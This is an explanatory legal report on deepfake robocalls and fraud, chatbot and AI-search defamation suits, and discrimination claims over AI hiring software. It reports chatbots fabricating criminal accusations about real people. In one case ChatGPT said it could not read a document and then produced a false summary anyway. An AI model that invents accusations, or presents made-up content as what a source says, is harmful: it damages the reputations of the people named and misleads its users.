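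Kramer's lawyers contested the first charge by arguing that there had been no real election. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, and it had not approved the January vote. Kramer called the vote a meaningless straw poll and said the voter suppression law did not apply to it. The state asked the judge to exclude this argument. The Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025) reports that Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because Kramer's understanding of the committee's actions was relevant to his motive and intent. Leonard accepted as fact that the state had held a lawful primary. The jurors would be told this but were free to disagree.

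The defence to the second charge was narrower. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate. Biden was not on the ballot and won through write-in votes.

Kramer also testified that he made the calls to warn the public about AI in politics, and described them as "my one good deed this year". That motive would not rule out the mental state the statute requires, since a person can knowingly try to deter voters in order to make a point about technology. But a jury that believed him might have doubted that he was trying to keep anyone from voting. Kramer had given Sullivan the same explanation by telephone, and she testified that she did not believe it.

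The jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. The verdict means the state failed to convince this jury beyond reasonable doubt of at least one element of each charge. It does not establish that the calls were lawful or set a precedent for other courts. It also provides little evidence about AI, since the arguments about the primary and Biden's candidacy would have been equally available to someone who had imitated the president without a computer.

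New Hampshire had by then passed new laws. One, from 2024, requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content in the 90 days before an election, and lets candidates and election officials sue over deceptive deepfakes of themselves. Another made the fraudulent use of deepfakes a crime, according to Akin Gump's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024). These laws came too late to apply to Kramer, and they may not settle every argument his lawyers raised. If only a candidate or an official can sue under the disclosure law, a court may still have to decide whether someone in Biden's position was a candidate.

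### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who received the call sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. The companies settled. Kramer never responded, so the court entered a default, which means it treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable on all four claims:

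- He had tried to intimidate or coerce people out of voting, in violation of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.
- He was responsible for calls to homes in an artificial or prerecorded voice, in violation of the 1991 robocall law.
- He had sent a recorded political message without identifying who was behind it and who had paid for it, as state law requires.
- He had knowingly misrepresented where a political call came from, which state law also forbids.

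The magistrate judge explained that the acquittal did not block these claims, because they arose under different statutes with a lower standard of proof. The state-law claims also avoided the prosecution's weak points, because Kramer had plainly hidden the source of the calls regardless of whether the primary counted or Biden was a candidate in it.

All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway, so they might have struggled to prove a loss. They did not need to, because the statutes set the damages in advance. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the state laws, and the court tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. He therefore owed the three individual plaintiffs $22,500. The same award for each of the 9,581 calls would have come to about $72 million.

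In November 2025 the district judge adopted the report and banned Kramer from running similar schemes anywhere in the country. The decision is a weak precedent, although a lawyer for the League called it a "critical" one. Kramer did not contest the facts, and the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Courts disagree on that question.

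### Whether Kramer has paid

Kramer had paid neither the fine nor the damages when Insurance Journal (2025) reported on the case that December. He said he would not pay the voters, called their lawsuit a publicity stunt and pointed to his acquittal. The voters' lawyers said they would consider further action. The judgment is binding, and interest accrues on it until he pays.

The much larger fine has less legal force. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), AT&T and Verizon argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the FCC's procedure for imposing fines denied them their right to a jury. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, reasoning that the FCC's orders do not oblige anyone to pay. No interest or penalty accrues if the recipient refuses. The government can collect only if the Justice Department sues within five years and proves the whole case again, before a jury if the defendant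 wants one.

The FCC used the same procedure against Kramer, so the decision implies that he does not yet owe the $6 million. The Justice Department has until about the end of September 2029 to sue him, but it does not have to. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that the ruling may make other companies and individuals more willing to refuse to pay.

### Arup and fraud for money

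In the same month as the Biden calls, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam until he or she joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee then made 15 transfers, totaling about $25 million, to five bank accounts.

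None of the arguments that helped Kramer would help the people who defrauded Arup. They lied to obtain money and got it, which is fraud by any ordinary definition. Hong Kong police treated the case as obtaining property by deception, an offence that does not depend on the technology used. But the police had made no arrests when Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim. Kramer had used his own name with an American company that kept records and answered subpoenas. Organised fraudsters can work from another country and move the money before the victim notices, so the police may need help from several governments to identify them and bring them to court.

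The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, though not all of this fraud involved AI. About $2.8 billion came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. This is the category closest to the Arup case. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice or message was synthetic, and many never report their losses. Prosecutions of AI-enabled fraud are also hard to count, because wire fraud is the same offence whether or not the defendant used AI.

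### Longer sentences for using AI

Some officials would keep the existing offences but punish them more severely when the offender used AI. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous. They could do this under existing law, because federal sentencing guidelines for fraud already recommend more prison time for larger losses and sophisticated methods.

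Only Congress can change the maximum sentence. In November 2025, Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. The usual maximum for wire fraud was then 20 years, whether or not the offender had used AI.

Longer prison sentences would do little about the problem in the Arup case. If a fraudster has a 1% chance of conviction, raising the sentence from 20 years to 30 adds about five weeks to the expected punishment. Keeping the sentence at 20 years and raising the chance of conviction to 2% would add about ten weeks, but it would require more investigators and better cooperation between countries.

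## Defamation: false statements produced by chatbots and AI search

Steve Kramer wrote the script for the fake Biden call, so investigators could show what he knew and intended. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, no person wrote the accusation, and the company behind the chatbot may not learn of it until the victim complains. Defamation law covers such false accusations, but the victim must prove that someone was at fault.

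Governments leave AI defamation to private lawsuits, so victims have to pay for their own lawyers, find out who read the falsehood and prove the case themselves. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot as of late 2025.

### What the victim must prove

A US defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact about the claimant, publication, fault and damage, though the details vary between states. Publication means communicating the statement to at least one other person, so a private message is enough.

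The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private individual usually has to prove only negligence, which courts measure against the care a reasonable publisher would take. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is irrelevant to this test, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The claimant must meet it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

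Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor took a bribe, when the culprit was someone else with the same name. The reporter was negligent if they failed to check which person the court records referred to, and acted with actual malice if they knew the records referred to someone else and published the story anyway. In either case, a court can examine what the reporter knew, but when a chatbot produces a false statement, there is no reporter whose knowledge the court can examine.

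### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave to Frederick Riehl, a journalist. Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then entered a link to the document. ChatGPT responded that it had no internet access and could not read the file, but after Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money while serving as its treasurer and chief financial officer.

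Walters had never held that position, and the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl was unusually well placed to notice the mistake because he sat on the foundation's board and already had a press release about the case. He established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment because the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. The judge gave three grounds. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes them as independent, so any one was enough for OpenAI to win.

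One ground for the ruling was that the output did not state a fact in the legal sense. The test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably understand the words as describing actual events. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he did not believe the accusation.

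This reasoning depends heavily on who Riehl was. Someone with no connection to the foundation would have had fewer reasons to doubt the summary. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *Large Libel Models*, gives disclaimers much less weight. He argues that a user who accepts a chatbot's terms may give up some of their own rights, but not those of a stranger whom the chatbot accuses of a crime. He also argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise the risk of error is considerable. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if a general warning were always enough, there would be no point in bringing such cases. An analysis from AEI, a think tank, is more favourable to the ruling because the ruling rewards companies for being open about their products' flaws.

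OpenAI also won on fault. The ABA Journal reports that Walters's lawyer argued that the company was negligent in releasing a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge, Cason, replied that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Otherwise a company would be strictly liable for every error its chatbot made, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and did not rebut expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors.

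Goldman notes that comparing OpenAI with its industry favors OpenAI, which largely sets the industry's standard. A smaller developer might struggle to match OpenAI's precautions. Another claimant could have an expert name a specific precaution that OpenAI failed to take, such as checking that a source supports an accusation of crime before displaying it.

The judge also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, but he had not proved even negligence.

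The last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. Some states presume that certain accusations, such as of a crime, harm a person's reputation. Walters relied on this presumption, but he had admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him. Georgia law also barred him from punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The ruling is a limited guide to other cases because it comes from a trial court in one state, the claimant had lost nothing, and the reader was not fooled. As of 15 November 2026, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation disputes, had found no report of an appeal.

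### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its customers believed a false statement from Google about the company. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The customers said they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued the company.

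Executives who did their own searches found the same claim in an AI Overview, the summary Google generates above its ordinary search results. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Google also suggested searches about a settlement when they typed the company's name, and that they tried and failed to correct the errors with Google's tools. Wolf River sued in March 2025. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint alleges that none of the websites Google cited for the claim contained it.

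If Wolf River can prove these allegations, it avoids most of the weaknesses in Walters's case. Its customers acted on the summary, had no inside knowledge to check it against, and saw links beside it that could have made it look more reliable. A court might treat a local contractor as a private claimant, in which case negligence would be enough. In a letter to Google, the company also put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. It would still have to show that the false summary caused the cancellations, which would be easier if former customers testified about why they left.

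No court has yet decided these questions. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. As of mid-November, 20 months after Wolf River sued, 報新聞 had found no ruling on whether the summary was defamatory.

### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity policies, has sued two AI companies. In April 2025 he sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had produced false statements about him, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August for an undisclosed sum and made Starbuck an adviser on political bias and errors in its AI. A court would not normally order such an appointment, but because the case settled, it produced no ruling for other victims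 to rely on.

Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. He listed 22 outputs from its AI tools, including false reports that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case. It accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the statements, and objected that he had not named anyone the statements had misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

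In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. This is a lower standard than in federal courts, which require a claim to be plausible. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The ruling allows Starbuck to gather evidence from Google but does not decide whether Google defamed him.

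Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams gave two reasons for not following it at this stage. First, the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of the warnings that Riehl saw, while Adams had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw. Second, Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the accusation as defamatory, not that a reader believed it. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have helped OpenAI less if Walters had been able to sue under Delaware law.

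Starbuck's evidence of publication is thin. He says two people he does not identify asked him about false claims they got from Google's AI. He also relies on the AI's own statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim its AI habitually produced falsehoods and then trust its figures. Adams let him use the figure for now because it was possible that the tool tracked its users.

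Google argued that Starbuck's claim was governed by the law of Tennessee, where he lives, and that Tennessee does not presume harm. Adams found that his allegations of emotional distress were sufficient even under that law. Starbuck says he fears someone will attack him or his family because of the false accusations.

### Whose knowledge counts

Starbuck and Google agree, for now, that he is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice. But software cannot know, in the way the law requires, that a sentence is false, and no Google employee wrote the disputed sentences. US courts require a claimant suing an organisation to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, these are usually the reporter and the editor. At an AI company, they could be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it or the staff who handle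 complaints.

Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may look for recklessness when a company designs, trains and releases a model, and again when it fails to correct a false statement after learning of it. *Walters* shows how difficult it is for claimants to prove recklessness at the earlier stage. Every developer knows that its model will sometimes make false statements, but nobody knows whom the model will accuse, or of what, before it generates the sentence. A developer that knows its model makes errors may also be making serious efforts to reduce them.

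Starbuck has tried to avoid this difficulty by claiming that Google designed its AI to harm him. His evidence is again the AI's own output, which said it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before either side had gathered evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this attempt to use a chatbot's output as evidence against its maker. Such output deserves little weight without other evidence, because a model that can invent a shooting can also invent an account of its own design. Google's internal documents and usage records would be a better source on the model's design and its users.

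Starbuck's complaints to Google are more promising evidence. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about the problem. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs in the lawsuit came after both letters, the first on 14 August.

Adams had not seen the letters, so they may not settle the matter. If Starbuck complained only about the Capitol riot, Google had notice of that claim, which its AI repeated on four later dates, but not of the AI's October claim about a shooting. Google also objected that the letters went to its lawyers rather than to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI's outputs, and left the question for later. If courts accept Google's argument, a company could protect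 itself by keeping complaints away from the people able to act on them.

### Volokh's argument for liability after notice

Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models?* that a company may act with actual malice if someone has told it about a specific falsehood and it refuses to do anything. Nobody at the company knows about the statement until the complaint, but after that, each repetition the company could have prevented looks more like a choice. In practice, companies would need a way to receive complaints, assess them and block particular statements.

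A federal case in Illinois shows what such a claim might look like. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving life without parole. Google was defending his lawsuit by September 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that an AI Overview repeated the statement in June 2026, and that other false statements continued into late September. Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed that month. If the allegations are true, Google would find it hard to argue that nobody there knew about the false statement that he was serving a life sentence.

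Holding a company liable only after it has been notified of a false statement does little for the first victim. Wolf River's customers had already started cancelling when it discovered the false summary, and a later correction would not bring them back. To recover for harm that occurred before the first complaint, a claimant would probably have to show that the AI developer was negligent in designing or testing the model.

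Companies may also find it difficult to act on a notice. A newspaper can delete a sentence from its website, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time and can express the same accusation in many ways. Blocking every answer that includes a person's name would work better, but would also suppress accurate information about that person and anyone with the same name. A company may also be unable to tell whether a complaint is true. If keeping a false statement could cost it millions and removing a true one costs it almost nothing, it will tend to remove any statement that draws a complaint. People with criminal convictions could use this to suppress accurate statements about their crimes.

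In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh considers the cost of many claims, including bad ones. If a company would spend $400,000 defending a case it is certain to win, it saves $300,000 by accepting a $100,000 settlement offer. A rule that makes bad claims harder to dismiss early could therefore raise the cost of offering a chatbot, even if courts decide every case correctly.

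Volokh's *The First Stab Theory* suggests that the best argument for protecting AI companies may be that a chatbot's answer can be a useful first attempt at research, which the user then checks. Riehl used ChatGPT in roughly this way. But the argument is less persuasive for AI search, which many people use to get an answer without reading further. A customer who sees a false statement about a solar contractor may move on to the next company without checking it.

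Volokh, in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, quotes a response from Goldberg, a tort law expert. Goldberg accepts most of Volokh's analysis, including the conclusion that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but he thinks the prospects for liability are in some ways "less grim" than Volokh does.

A narrower version of the notice rule appears in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*. It would limit liability to cases that meet three conditions:

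- The AI made up a specific factual accusation that nobody can trace to an existing source. If it repeated someone else's claim, the victim should generally pursue that person.
- The user did not ask for the accusation or put it in the prompt.
- The company received a notice that identified the exact prompt and output and explained the error.

Walters would lose under this rule because he never contacted OpenAI. Wolf River's allegations appear to meet the first two conditions, so its case might depend on what it told Google and when. Starbuck would have to answer Google's accusation that he provoked the outputs. Victims could struggle to meet the condition about exact prompts, because they often hear about a false answer from someone else and may never see what that person typed.

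### Section 230 and a model's own words

Internet companies have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user falsely calls a neighbour a thief, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service itself helped create or develop.

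When a user asks a chatbot a question, the company's model composes the answer. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, has said the law "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, also conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

AI companies could reply that their models only remix information that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist before the model produced it. Wolf River's allegation about the cited websites would therefore also help it here. Google would have a better argument if an AI Overview had accurately quoted a newspaper that got the facts wrong.

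The court did not decide *Walters* under Section 230, and Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case did not include it. The closest rulings concern advertising. In March 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. The claimants had sued over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks, and they alleged that Meta's generative AI had contributed to the wording. In a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the claimants objected to how Facebook's algorithms had promoted the advertisements, and the court accepted the Section 230 defence. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the *Bouck* claimants later lost because federal securities law blocked their claims.

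These decisions distinguish writing content from handling what others have written. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes two similar decisions from the same court. *Ryan v. X* (2024) held that a platform keeps its protection if it uses generative AI to moderate posts, while *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) suggested that using it to improve advertisements may fall outside the law. A chatbot that invents an accusation is more clearly writing content than a tool that edits an advertiser's text. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at the start of a case involving generative AI.

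Losing Section 230 immunity would not by itself make a company liable, since the claimant would still have to prove fault and damage. The First Amendment would also apply. Volokh argues in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that it should protect AI output as fully as the output of the *New York Times*, but newspapers are also liable for knowing or reckless falsehoods. Companies' free-speech defences in chatbot injury suits raise different issues.

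### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has held Google responsible for false statements in AI Overviews. Two publishing companies in Munich sued after the summaries wrongly linked them to scams and questionable business practices. They had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in 2026, but Google did not correct the information (ASIS International, 2026).

Search engines usually have some protection in such disputes because their results link to websites that other people control. But the summaries contained connections that Google's AI had invented. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes the decision as apparently the first to hold Google directly responsible for false claims in an AI Overview.

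The publishers' allegations closely resemble Wolf River's, but the publishers obtained a ruling on responsibility within months of their letter. Google objected to the decision in June 2026, described the errors as narrow and specific, and said it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

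## Discrimination: hiring software and the case against Workday

A person defamed by a chatbot has to prove that someone was at fault. American anti-discrimination law includes a claim that does not require proof of knowledge or intent, so it is better suited to software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. But the claim depends on statistics that applicants rarely have, and since 2025 the federal agencies best placed to obtain them have been giving up such cases.

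### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is deliberate discrimination, as when a manager throws away applications from women. Disparate impact can arise from a neutral practice, and the Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The requirements shut out many Black workers and had little to do with how well anyone did the work. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

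In 1991 Congress wrote the disparate-impact claim into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how the burden of proof moves between the two sides. Suppose an employer's software marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and fewer women than men pass.

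1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. It is not enough that most of the employer's staff are men; they have to connect the difference to the rule about gaps.
2. The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps with evidence that people with long gaps perform worse in that job.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on women, such as a skills test.

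Age claims come under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and are easier for employers to defend against because they can win by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

A disparate-treatment claim, unlike a disparate-impact claim, requires a person who wanted the discriminatory result, and with screening software there may be no such person. A developer can remove race, sex and age from a model's inputs and still get a biased result, because other inputs correlate with them. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* lists years of experience as a possible proxy for age, employment gaps for disability, and membership of certain institutions for race.

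The requirement to identify a particular practice looks harder to meet, since a model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways its developer cannot separate. Congress addressed a version of this problem in 1991, when it allowed courts to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if applicants can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

### The four-fifths comparison

Applicants usually begin by comparing pass rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's pass rate (42%) is 0.70 of the men's (60%). Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of disparate impact. The software would have had to pass 48 women to reach that ratio.

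The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and it ignores the number of applicants. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least as large as the one in the example would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. With 50 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the probability of such a gap occurring by chance would be about 7%, which many statisticians would not treat as significant.

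Software that screens very large numbers of people creates the opposite problem. If it passes 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. The guidelines allow enforcers to act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant.

Combining results can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool passes 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for one job, and 40 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women for another. Its overall pass rate is 60% for both sexes, even though it may be unfair to women in one job and to men in the other. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found an AI hiring tool could pass an audit in the aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

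These calculations don't show why the gap exists. The women in the first example might have had fewer of the required qualifications. Even if the software caused the gap, the employer could argue that its criteria were necessary for the job. A ratio of 0.70 therefore helps applicants prove only part of the first step and doesn't address the other two.

The guideline may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel noted that the Uniform Guidelines were still in effect but declared them unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC has said its action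 would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines. Applicants could still compare pass rates in court, since Title VII requires proof of a disparate impact but does not mention the four-fifths rule.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

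His CV did not state his race or age, but it listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and his graduation year, 1995. Some employers also required a personality test, and he said people with depression and anxiety were likely to do worse on it.

Workday argued that the statutes covered employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the main part of this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII and the statutes on age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers had given Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview, Workday could be liable as their agent.

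Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin considered it irrelevant that software did this instead of a person reading CVs.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool that, unknown to them, screens out every graduate of a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable if the vendor were not an agent. Workday said Congress should close any such gap, but Lin saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix" because Congress had already included agents in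 the definition.

Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers, whereas Mobley found the jobs himself. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law in that court, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. His claims therefore depended on disparate impact.

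The ruling on agency is important for AI vendors but still provisional, because Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true and no appeals court has reviewed the decision. It exposes vendors to lawsuits without relieving employers, who remain responsible for discrimination in their own hiring even when they use another company's software.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of a nationwide group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday said it made no recommendations, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the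 match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant with a "low" score might count as someone Workday had declined to recommend.

Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and it only gives people notice of the case and the chance to join. Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the size of an alleged wrong was no reason to deny notice to those affected. The 1.1 billion figure is a poor measure of the AI features' effect because it includes applications that no AI had scored.

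Two rulings in 2026 kept the case going. In March, Lin held that the age statute allows job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. She found persuasive the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants, although courts no longer have to defer to agencies on such questions. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so this is an obvious point for Workday to raise on appeal. In June, Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability.

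The plaintiffs asked Lin in September to certify classes for the other claims as well. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), a radio station, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that a Workday witness testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

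Mobley's record was enough to start a lawsuit, but proving a disparate impact will take data on many applicants. If each of 100 applications had an independent one-in-13 chance of an offer, only about one applicant in 3,000 would be rejected every time. But chances vary greatly between jobs and applicants. If the chance were 2% for each application, about 13% of applicants would be rejected all 100 times.

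Workday says the plaintiffs do not have that data. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November, in which the company opposed the new classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Workday:

- There is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of those people.
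- The data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age, so their expert did not analyse it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

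The last argument is weaker than it looks, because when 12 out of 13 applications fail anyway, applicants will report similar experiences with both groups of employers even if the software is biased. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature. The plaintiffs need age data for that test, and without it they will struggle to prove that the software caused a disparity.

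Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, each member would have to sue alone, which few could afford over a single lost job. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does.

### What rejected applicants can find out

The missing age data is part of a wider lack of evidence. Rejected applicants seldom learn whether software scored their applications, what scores it gave or how other applicants fared. The vendor may have the scores and the employer the hiring decisions, while neither has recorded applicants' age or race. Employers have good reason not to ask for this information, because having it invites accusations of disparate treatment, but without it nobody can calculate the ratio of selection rates between groups.

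A court can fill some of the gaps. In 2025 Lin noted that a graduation year could serve as a proxy for age, and that Workday's contracts allowed it to access customers' data under a court order. But applicants can get such material only if their suit survives a motion to dismiss. Mobley's did because he had applied for so many jobs and had received a rejection in the middle of the night. Someone who had applied for three jobs would have had no comparable evidence.

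Job applicants may also be able to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute that gives people rights to see and correct certain reports that companies sell about them. Applicants in California have sued Eightfold AI under the Act, alleging that the company compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". If the Act covers AI rankings, applicants could find out how a vendor had assessed them without first having to prove discrimination.

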